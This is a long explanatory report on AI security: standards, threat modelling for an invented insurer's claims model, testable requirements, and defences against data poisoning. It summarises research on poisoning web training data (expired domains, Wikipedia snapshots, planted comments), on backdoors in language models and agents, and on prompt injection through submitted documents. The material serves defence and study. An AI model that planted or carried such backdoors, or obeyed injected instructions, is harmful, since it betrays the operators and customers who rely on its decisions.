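In the United States, NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. Federal agencies must draw on the catalogue for their information systems, while private companies may choose to use it. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project had "Securing AI Systems" in its name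 until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to follow an executive order that makes "super intelligence" the official federal term for AI.

NIST's work on the overlays is behind schedule. It had aimed to issue a public draft of the first one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, for discussion at a workshop, and that outline was still the latest text on the project's page in late October. The overlays will be guidance, from which organisations can borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as they find useful.

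SP 800-53 controls are attractive because many organisations already run audits against them and NIST publishes procedures for assessing each one. An assessor can use these procedures to establish that access restrictions on the training data exist and work. The procedures are less useful for deciding whether a model trained on that data will resist an image crafted to mislead it.

### Broad rules and testable rules

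It makes sense to keep a baseline broad because it has to cover very different systems. ETSI illustrates its provisions with a hospital chatbot, a fraud detector and a law firm's research tool, among others. A limit on how many pixels an attacker may change is meaningless for a chatbot, and a failure rate that is tolerable in a research tool could be disastrous in a system that approves payments. Specific tests also become outdated, so a system could pass one based on last year's attacks and still be defeated by newer ones.

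Much of the ETSI text consists of established good practice. Many of the incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected stemmed from neglecting that practice, so broad rules also address a real problem. ETSI also promises robust assurance and lower compliance costs, but offers no measurements of either.

Some of these rules can be tested, so the complaint that they cannot be is only partly right. Two assessors would usually agree on whether a developer keeps an inventory of its models or has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but they could easily disagree on whether a system "withstands" attacks or has an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. The provisions that are harder to assess are the ones that deal most directly with the model itself, where ordinary security practice helps least. A company could therefore satisfy every provision that is easy to check and still run a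 model that can be defeated with few resources.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the general duty broad and require each provider to state in writing which attacker it assumed and what result it would accept. The CEN and CENELEC draft partly follows this approach. Providers might choose a conveniently weak attacker, but an assessor or a customer can challenge a written choice. Even a well-chosen test shows only that the attacks in it failed, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave in 1975. None of these texts yet specifies the attacker for a particular system, so its designers have to do that themselves.

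## Deciding what the system must withstand and writing the requirements

Designers specify the attackers for their own system in a threat model and base its security requirements on that. Published methods differ in detail, but the work usually goes in this order:

1. State the intended function and the worst outcomes.
2. List the assets and the connections between them.
3. List the possible attackers and the access each one has.
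4. Match each attacker to known classes of attack.
5. Rank the resulting threats by harm and likelihood.
6. Write requirements for the threats that matter.
7. Record the risks that the owner accepts.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts most of these steps in the planning stage, before anyone selects a model or a data source, when a risky source is still easy to drop. In its scheme, a business owner sets the goals with help from outside security experts, and an architect turns the resulting requirements into a design. Few small companies will have all eight of the roles it describes, but someone still has to represent the business, because neither a data scientist nor a security engineer can decide how much loss is acceptable.

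### The threat model of an invented insurer

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to handle claims. The company and its figures are invented. The system reads the documents claimants submit and automatically pays claims of up to £1,000. The insurer downloaded the model, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on past claims and public text, and runs it on rented servers. On a normal day, the system receives 2,000 claims and pays 500 of them, averaging £300 each, for a total of £150,000.

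The system is meant to pay valid small claims quickly and leave the rest to staff. The most dramatic bad outcome is a day on which it pays every claim at the limit. That would cost £2 million, more than 13 times the normal daily total, or more if the attackers sent in extra claims. A less noticeable outcome could cost more over time. Ten false claims a day at £1,000 each would cost £3.65 million over a year, but they would add less than 7% to daily payments, which staff might mistake for ordinary variation. The system could also refuse valid claims, which would hurt customers and might take longer to discover.

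Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends asking at this stage which actions the system should never take. For the insurer, one such action might be paying into an account that does not belong to the policyholder. Ordinary software can enforce a rule like that without relying on the model.

The assets include the model file, the past claims, the public text, the model's instructions and the link to the payment system. Microsoft advises teams to describe the system as it actually operates, rather than as the design documents describe it, because AI systems often fail in the gaps between components. At the insurer, one easily missed connection is that claims the system pays today become past claims, which the insurer may use to train the next version. A fraudster who gets a false claim paid therefore also adds an example of a "valid" claim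 to the training data. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) includes the same loop from the running application back to its data.

Batzolis and colleagues sort attackers by access into outsiders, insiders, supply-chain intermediaries and end users. This is useful because different defences work against each class. For example, checking inputs helps an insurer against a dishonest claimant, but not against a model that someone altered before the insurer downloaded it.

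| Attacker | Access | Possible attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Sends documents and learns whether the insurer pays | Indirect prompt injection; evasion; false claims that later enter the training data |
| Author or editor of public text | Changes pages that the insurer collects for training | Data poisoning, possibly to plant a backdoor |
| Claims handler | Edits the records of past claims | Data poisoning |
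| Supplier of the model, or the site that distributes it | Changes the model before the download | Backdoor |
| Intruder or dishonest employee at the server company | Reaches the running system | Replacing the model; rewriting its instructions; altering decisions |

A team can fill in the last column by answering questions such as those in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. These include who trains the model, who runs it, whether the system adds outside data to the model's input and whether the output can trigger actions. The answers determine which threats apply. In the insurer's case, a supplier trained the original model and the insurer trained it further, so the insurer has to consider both a poisoned download and poisoned data of its own.

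### Ranking the threats

The OWASP AI Exchange follows common practice and ranks risks by combining likelihood with severity. Likelihood depends on the attackers' motive, access, skills and budget, the number of potential attackers, their risk of getting caught and any record of past attempts. A lack of motive can rule out a threat that is technically possible. A patient who sends a photograph for a skin diagnosis normally gains nothing by fooling the model, unless the diagnosis supports a claim for compensation.

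Dishonest claimants rank near the top of the insurer's list. They want money, they don't need to break into anything, and there may be many of them. Someone who plants text on the web is much less sure of a reward, because the insurer may never collect the page and the text may have no useful effect on the model. An intruder on the servers is probably rarer than a dishonest claimant but could cause the £2 million loss in a day.

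Microsoft argues against multiplying impact by likelihood. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service, so a low likelihood is falsely reassuring. Microsoft would rank threats by impact and use likelihood only to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automated controls for frequent ones. The argument about scale hardly applies to the insurer, which at 2,000 claims a day would see a one-in-a-million event about once every 500 days. But attacks are not random, because a claimant who finds a document that works can send a similar one the next day and tell others about it. Microsoft's approach is therefore safer for deliberate attacks, even in a small system.

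### What the published aids are good for

Published aids help with different steps, and none covers them all. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. It is most useful for matching attackers to attacks and, later, for planning tests. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release contained about 101 techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage. One tactic covers the levels of access to a model, from querying a public service to holding the model's parameters, which helps a team state what each attacker can reach.

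MITRE now updates the catalogue every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so a threat model should record which release the team used. Users can filter the techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's own framework, criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks, covering agents poorly and not prescribing controls. Part of this criticism is out of date, because by May 2026 MITRE and its partners had expanded the coverage of agents and added more than ten mitigations. But a catalogue of known attacks still cannot list the next new one. ATLAS also leaves its users to rank the attacks. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risks, describes ATLAS as a source of threat intelligence and not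 a scoring framework.

The OWASP AI Exchange covers more of the procedure than the other aids. It follows its questions with guidance on estimating likelihood, choosing controls, dividing responsibility with suppliers and accepting the remaining risk. It suits a team that has a design but does not yet know which threats apply. The questions are useful because the full document, at more than 300 pages, is too long to read through for one project. It covers only risks specific to AI, so the insurer would also have to assess its payment software and rented servers using ordinary security methods.

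Microsoft's older questions work best in a meeting. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote them for *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* because security engineers and data scientists rarely have the same skills and need a structured way to talk. One is, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Another is how the team would attack its own data sources to harm a competitor. These are still good questions about training data and suppliers. The severity ratings for the attacks are less useful because they are largely fixed in advance. Marshall and colleagues rate targeted misclassification as critical, which is right for a system that pays claims but too high for one that recommends films.

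The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group on machine-learning security, starts from the system's design. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divide a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and list 78 risks. They illustrate this division by mapping Google's translation system onto the components. The list includes engineering weaknesses, such as results that nobody can reproduce, as well as attacks. It suits a detailed review by people who know the system well, but they have to work out for themselves which attacker could exploit each weakness.

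In January 2024 BIML published a version for language models that lists 81 risks. McGraw places 23 of them in the "black box" foundation model, the general-purpose model on which others build. The insurer takes on many of these when it downloads the model. It probably doesn't have the original training data, so it cannot remove these risks itself and can only choose another supplier or limit what the model may do.

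A small team would probably do best to start with the OWASP questions and then look up the remaining threats in ATLAS. The Berryville analysis takes more effort, which is easier to justify when a wrong output could do serious harm.

### Writing a requirement that a system can fail

Once the team has ranked the threats, it needs to write requirements in a form that someone else can check:

> An attacker with *stated access* must not be able to cause *a stated harm* beyond *a stated bound*, as shown by *a stated test*.

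Suppose the insurer's first draft reads, "The claims system shall be resilient to manipulated documents." This is about as open as the ETSI baseline's duty to "withstand" attacks, and almost any system could pass. A testable version might be:

> A claimant who can send any documents through the claims website, and who knows how the system works but cannot change it, must not be able to get an invalid claim approved for automatic payment in more than 1% of attempts. Before each release, testers who did not build the system send 300 invalid claims to a copy that cannot pay out, using attacks designed with knowledge of its defences. The release goes ahead only if the copy approves none of them.

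The number 300 follows from the 1% bound. If attacks really succeeded 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so a system at the limit would pass only about one time in 20, and a worse one less often. With 50 attempts, the same system would pass about 60% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. The insurer learns little about other kinds of attack from three hundred variations on one idea, so the test plan should also list the kinds that testers must try. Sending the same invalid claims without manipulation also helps. If the system approves those, it has an ordinary accuracy problem that the insurer needs to fix before measuring the effect of an attack.

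The bound is a business decision. If fraudsters send 100 invalid claims a day for £1,000 each and 1% succeed, the insurer loses an average of £1,000 a day. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a framework for assessing the security of generative AI, includes a case study in which defences cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%. Under the same assumptions, a 15% success rate would cost the insurer £15,000 a day. A team that had not chosen a bound beforehand could report such a large improvement as a success and release the system.

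Limiting the attack success rate does not limit the total loss either, because attackers can send more claims. The insurer therefore also needs a limit on automatic payments that applies whatever the model decides.

BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues against using a published benchmark as the stated test. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Even a score obtained without such exploits would not measure how often the insurer's own system approves invalid claims.

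The other attackers in the table need their own requirements. For the person who edits public text, the stated access should include how much of the training data they could change. McGraw and colleagues ask engineers to consider this fraction, and without it nobody can design a fair poisoning test.

### A risk that a Siemens team set aside

The owner will accept some risks without writing a requirement. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends keeping these in a risk register, a list that gives each risk's severity, owner, status and planned treatment. The register should also include the reason for accepting a risk, as a case from Siemens illustrates.

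*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that looks for high-impedance ground faults in a power grid by analysing voltage and current over time. Such faults can start wildfires and are hard even for specialists to identify. The researchers, all from Siemens, demonstrated their method for managing AI risks by simulating its use in a four-hour interview, held over three sessions, with the lead data scientist and domain expert. The paper works through four of the 24 hazards on the researchers' list, including lack of robustness.

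The team judged it "extremely unlikely" that the network would receive adversarial data, because an attacker would need extreme effort to create the data and get them into the system. It set aside robustness to such data and concentrated on noisy measurements, for which it planned a test with simulated disturbances and a maximum acceptable drop in performance.

Schnitzer and colleagues give effort as their only reason, but other facts about the system support the decision. The network reads electrical measurements, not files that strangers upload, so an attacker would probably need access to the grid's equipment or network. Someone with that access may have simpler ways to cause damage. Also, when the network detects a fault, it only alerts a person, who decides what to do.

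However, human review protects mainly against false alarms. If an attacker disguises a real fault as normal current, no alert goes out and the person has nothing to review. Missing a fault is arguably the more dangerous error, because it can lead to a fire.

Several things could overturn the judgement. Schnitzer and colleagues say the project currently provides decision support, so a later version might switch off lines by itself. New remote sensors could make it easier to feed in false measurements. A well-funded group that wants to damage a grid may be willing to make an extreme effort, and an insider may not need to. The team also proposed retraining the network on data from each new location to cope with differences between grids, and each new data source is another place where someone could tamper with the training data.

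The decision was incomplete by Microsoft's standard. Microsoft says that low likelihood "is not a stopping point" and that every identified threat needs a response plan. Schnitzer and colleagues report no such plan for adversarial input and mention no security specialist in the interviews. This may be because the case was a demonstration of the method, not a full security review.

The most useful part of the case for other designers is that a team has to justify in writing every hazard it includes or excludes. The recorded reason for excluding adversarial input is the effort an attacker would need, so an engineer who later connects a new sensor can see that the reason may no longer hold. If the team had left adversarial input off the list without comment, nobody could tell whether it had considered the threat or forgotten it. A stronger entry would also name the changes that reopen the decision,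 for example "review if the system can act without a person, or if measurements arrive over a new connection".

### How threat models fail

Teams often start from somebody else's list of risks, which is sensible if they then adapt it. McGraw and colleagues say that each design should get its own analysis and offer their 78 risks only as a head start. A list copied unchanged can waste money. The OWASP AI Exchange describes many cases of protection against threats that did not matter, such as defending against the reconstruction of training data that are not sensitive.

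A copied list can also leave out the main threat. Marshall and colleagues wrote their questions in 2019, before the term "prompt injection" existed. If the insurer used only those questions, it would examine its past claims and suppliers thoroughly, but none of the questions would cover instructions hidden in a claimant's documents. A manager without a security background would have little reason to doubt that the list was complete.

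Some threat models list attacks but not the access each attacker has. The requirement "malicious actors must not be able to corrupt claim decisions", for example, covers both a claimant and an intruder who controls the server. No AI model can meet it against the intruder, who can overwrite the decision, so that protection has to come from the platform. The requirement is also too vague to test against the claimant, because it omits what the claimant knows about the system and how many attempts to allow.

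A threat model that was right when the team wrote it can also become wrong when the system changes. Suppose the insurer's AI model can read medical reports but can only answer "pay" or "refer to staff". A hidden instruction to reveal someone's medical history is then a small risk, because the model has no way to send the history to the attacker. The OWASP AI Exchange gives a similar example of a threat that a team may leave untreated. Some months later, the insurer makes a seemingly minor change and lets the model email claimants to ask for missing documents. The model itself is the same, but it can now read sensitive data, take in text from strangers and send messages out, so the risk the team accepted has become serious.

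New data sources have the same effect. If the insurer starts to look up repair prices on the web, anyone who can edit those pages joins the list of possible attackers. Raising the limit for automatic payment from £1,000 to £5,000 makes a successful fraud worth up to five times as much, which may attract people who would not have bothered before, even though it gives no one a new way to attack.

The guidance agrees that teams should repeat the analysis. ETSI requires a new one when a setting changes, and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* calls the task ongoing "rather than a one-time checklist". In practice, the effort involved makes this difficult. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) reports that existing threat-modelling tools require manual work and security skills and are not adapted to language models. It proposes using a language model to keep the threat model up to date as the system changes,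 and the OWASP AI Exchange already offers an AI adviser that asks the user questions about a system. Such tools may save time, but they can only analyse connections that someone has described to them.

A simpler safeguard is to tie the review to approvals a company already requires. Anyone who requests a new permission or data source for the model would have to name the threat model entries the change affects, including accepted risks. The owner of those entries would have to agree before the change goes live.

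## Protecting the data a model learns from and looks up

Three of the attackers in the insurer's threat model act through its data: the claimant, the claims handler and the author of public text. Their success depends on how much data they can reach and how little malicious data it takes to change the model's behaviour.

Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes direct poisoning, in which someone changes the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, in which someone contaminates a source before the developers collect from it. Access controls on the insurer's storage help prevent the claims handler from changing the dataset, but they don't stop someone from editing a public web page that the developers later collect.

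### Data collected from the web

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a huge collection of mostly public web text. For years, researchers studying poisoning usually assumed that an attacker could get material into such a collection. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on ten popular datasets.

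Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures from those addresses. When an internet domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions. To test whether so small a share could affect a model, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the picture they had targeted in 60% of cases.

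Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever was on the page when they were taken. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They expected bans and limits on editing to prevent anyone from reaching that share. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned two of the image datasets by buying domains, and found none.

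Newer work has found a wider route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments that strangers post under articles and blog entries. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies nearly all the documents in several open training sets. About 3.4% of its pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments would survive the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those would pass the quality filters:

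0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker could therefore reach about 0.13% of the documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one recent training set. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, so spam protection on real sites could lower the figure. They also ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the text of the ads does not appear in the archived pages.

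### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training text, which would make attacks less practical as models grow and learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained every combination three times.

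The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish when its input contained a particular signal. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

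In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their percentage. They then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few comparisons to explain the differences.

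Kearns and Li's 1993 result ties the share of bad data a learner can tolerate to its overall error rate. A backdoor leaves almost every answer unchanged, so it can succeed by corrupting a tiny fraction of the data without contradicting that result.

However, gibberish and a change of language are simple effects, and leading models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

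Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous effect survives later training. They trained agents that run commands on a computer, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text and keeping all the later training clean. The signal could still make the agents issue an attacker's command. When the signal was one that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 600 million. When the signal was a rare one that an attacker would have to plant, even the largest agent did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

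When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the rare signal worked on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single run, but it suggests that causing a harmful action takes considerably more poison than causing gibberish. The figure of 250 documents therefore shows how little poison can be enough, but it isn't a threshold for every behaviour. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

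Graf and colleagues studied a different kind of poisoning, which made models favour one company over a competitor, and found that fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the effect. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the shift fell from 19 percentage points after pretraining to 2.6 after fine-tuning. A plausible explanation is that clean examples keep correcting a general preference but rarely contain a backdoor's signal, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor response.

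In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in a widely used training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, and the most popular open benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. Such a checker works regardless of how the error got into the model, but only in fields where someone has compiled the facts.

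### Fine-tuning, feedback and continuous learning

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and they are often written by contractors or drawn from a company's own records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a public model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a signal was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. The insurer therefore cannot count on thousands of genuine claims to dilute a few hundred false ones.

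Attackers can also corrupt a model through user feedback. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers and then train on the ratings. Google warns that someone could distort this feedback by deliberately encouraging wrong answers, and recommends recording where the ratings came from so that developers can trace the effect. Users of the image-sharing site who report harmless pictures as violent distort feedback in much the same way.

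Attackers get repeated chances to corrupt a system that keeps learning from its own traffic. *WAPP* (2026) describes a web firewall that watches requests to a site, learns what normal ones look like and blocks the rest. In a test on a username field with 990 legitimate training records, adding about two malicious records (0.2%) left the learned rules "degraded", and adding about five (0.5%) left them "broken". The test used a small learner in a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about language models, but many fraud and intrusion detectors learn in a similar way.

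The firewall's designers then filtered the traffic by signs of trustworthiness, such as how many different sources had sent a value and over how long a period. On a separate test set, this raised the score for resisting poison from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method. But in a field that accepted free text, the learned rules could let attacks through even when nobody had poisoned the training data, because almost anything can look normal there.

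### Documents that a model looks up

Many systems search a collection of documents for each question and give the model the best matches, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a document in the collection can change the answer without changing the model. For this to work, the search must select the planted document, and the model must base its answer on it rather than on the other documents. *ShieldRAG* (2026), which presents a defence, assumes an attacker who can add documents to the collection and understands how the system searches and answers. This assumption is realistic for collections that accept contributions from outsiders.

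A large collection offers little protection, because the model reads only what the search returns. If it reads five documents, one planted document is a fifth of its evidence, even in a collection of a million. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attacks that need only a single document. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that planted material can keep affecting answers across many questions and sessions. A false statement in the document is enough for the attack to work. The document does not need hidden instructions, which are a separate problem for the systems that act on the output.

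Suppose the insurer's model looks up repair prices on the web, and a garage posts inflated ones. The page would be relevant and well written, and most of it might be true. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that a defence that examines only the text relies on something the attacker controls. Comparing several independent price lists and knowing who published each one would help more. But some facts appear in only one place, and a system that ignores unconfirmed statements will miss them.

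### Inspecting and filtering the data

It is tempting to solve all this by looking at the data, but the numbers are discouraging. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the largest models learned from. If the documents in such a collection average 1,000 tokens, there are about 260 million of them. The chance that a random sample of 100,000 contains even one of the 250 is

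1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. At a minute per document, the sample would take one person about 42 working weeks. A 95% chance would take a sample of about 3.1 million, and the reader would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

Sampling works much better on small datasets. If the insurer trains on 200,000 past claims and 250 of them are false, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one false claim. Manual checks are worth paying for at that scale, especially if staff can compare each claim with an invoice or a bank record.

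Software can scan every document, but it has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents misses 250. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of clean documents, it discards 2.6 million of them.

Filters can miss almost all of the poisoned examples in a training set. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary answers to general questions. The answers never openly mentioned the subject the attack promoted, such as the United Kingdom, but the models came to favour it. The word-frequency filters and language-model judges the researchers tried flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the effect in most cases but did not eliminate it. None of the 11 defences applied to the data stopped the attack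 completely, although one, a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, stopped it for one of the four subjects.

In these experiments, Draganov and colleagues normally poisoned the whole dataset. When they varied the mixture, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Someone who contributes a few hundred examples to a large dataset would probably achieve little this way, so the danger comes from whoever supplies the entire set.

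Poisoned contributions can also evade filters by resembling ordinary training examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on such contributions, which were meant to make a model leak a company's data. Most configurations detected none of them. Filtering is still worthwhile against careless attackers. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the same kinds of filter found every example of a cruder, published backdoor.

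### What the safeguards cost and what they miss

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Less data; poorer coverage of some languages and subjects | Changes to a source that the developers trust |
| Recording address and date | Storage and staff time | Everything, until someone uses the record |
| Fixing content by hash | Loss of items that changed harmlessly | Poison already there when the maintainer made the hash |
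| Filtering | Computing time; loss of good data | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Limiting each contributor | Loss of genuine data from frequent contributors | Attackers with many identities; attacks that need few examples |
| Separating trusted from untrusted data | Extra storage and review | Insiders; poison that survives later clean training |

Developers who choose their sources can exclude anonymous pages that anyone can alter, but reputable sources are not always tightly controlled. Wikipedia is well respected, yet Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied its trusted editors' corrections before release, the share of vandalism they catch in time would rise to 90%, from about 50% with a five-minute delay. Model developers cannot require Wikipedia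 to do this, but they can ask how a source handles corrections before it releases a snapshot.

A provenance record should include where each item came from, when the developers collected it, who labelled or changed it, and which models they trained on it. The date matters as much as the address because an expired domain keeps the same address when its owner changes. Google recommends keeping such records for every dataset and every transformation, including human ratings. A record does not stop an attack, since a poisoned page can have an accurate record, but it lets the developers find other items from the same source and the models trained on them.

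Searching a dataset for past attacks is more exact when someone has kept the original files. Carlini and colleagues had the originals for one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, so they could compare them with what the same web addresses now returned. They found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. Nobody had saved the original files for LAION-400M, so they had to make a less exact comparison using numerical summaries of the pictures.

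A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. If the maintainer of a dataset publishes a hash for each picture, users can discard any picture that has changed since. Carlini and colleagues consider this complete protection against attackers who buy expired domains, and six of the datasets they had warned about added hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper did not include hashes.

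The reluctance may come from how many pictures a strict hash check would discard. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the rest. Looser fingerprints that ignore such edits would keep more pictures, but an attacker can craft a picture to match one. The insurer can avoid the problem by storing its own copy of every page it collects and hashing the copy. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes.

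Limits on how much each source can contribute work only if they match the attack. A rule that no source may supply more than 0.1% of a collection of 260 million documents still allows each source 260,000, about a thousand times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Defending against their kind of attack requires a limit on the number of documents. A percentage limit makes more sense against the kind that Draganov and colleagues studied. Either limit fails if one person can pose as hundreds, which is easy with web comments and harder with insurance policies.

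Separation means keeping web text, customers' submissions and staff-approved records in different stores with different permissions, so that a training job can read only what it needs. Graf and colleagues propose a similar separation within a web page, filtering visitors' comments more strictly than the article above them. Many developers already separate the stages of training, using web text for pretraining and private, curated data afterwards. Hu and colleagues' results show that the later training does not reliably remove corruption introduced during pretraining. Trusted data can also be corrupted, as with the labellers who sabotaged their work.

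A company the size of the insurer would probably get the best value from storing and hashing its own copies of the data, keeping provenance records and limiting who can contribute. These measures use ordinary software and don't rely on anyone recognising poisoned data by reading it. Filters can then remove crude poisoning attempts.

### A data requirement for the insurer

The claimant is the attacker for whom a limit helps most. In the earlier example, fraudsters got ten false claims a day past the system. If the insurer trains on every claim it pays, a year of this adds 3,650 false examples to the next version. A requirement against it might be:

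> A claimant who holds up to ten policies under different names and knows how the insurer selects training data must not be able to place more than 20 claims in any training set. Before each training run, testers who did not build the selection process submit 200 marked claims under ten invented policies to a copy of the system. Training goes ahead only if 20 or fewer of them reach the copy's training set.

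The simplest way to meet this is to accept at most two claims per policy into a training set. Ten policies then yield at most 20 claims, even if the insurer never notices that one person holds them all. The insurer still pays every valid claim but leaves the extra ones out of training. Most customers probably claim less often than that, so the rule should exclude little genuine data. The testers' claims have to look valid enough for the system to pay them, or the test would measure fraud detection instead of the limit.

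The insurer can test a limit of 20 planted claims by training several copies of the model with increasing numbers of them and testing each copy with the 300 invalid claims from its earlier requirement. If 50 planted claims lead to wrong payments and 20 do not, the limit has some support, at least for the kinds of false claim the testers thought of. The insurer should not derive the limit from the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, which concerned different behaviour in different models.

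Claims handlers need a separate requirement because they legitimately edit far more than 20 records. The insurer could have a second employee approve each of their changes, then store a hash of the approved record so that it can detect any later edit before training.

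## Checking the training procedure and models obtained from others

The insurer could check every record it trains on and still end up with a corrupted model, because a supplier trained the original. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to demonstrate that an outsourced model can carry a backdoor. Training a large neural network can take weeks on many processors, so many users pay a cloud service to do it or adapt a finished model. Gu and colleagues acted as a dishonest trainer and built a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits, then a more realistic one for US street signs. A customer who checked only accuracy would have accepted these networks, because they performed as well as the best available on the user's own training and validation samples and misbehaved only on inputs the attacker chose.

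### Corruption without poisoned data

A dishonest trainer can add poisoned examples to the data or change what the training code counts as an error. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, mention earlier attacks that added a malicious objective to the model's intended one. The model then learns its task and the backdoor in the same run, and a reviewer who inspects only the stored data finds nothing wrong.

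An attacker can also edit a finished model. Choudhary and colleagues added a backdoor to image classifiers that someone else had trained honestly by altering some of their weights. On one standard set of pictures, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. A drop of 8 points might alert a customer who knew how accurate the original was.

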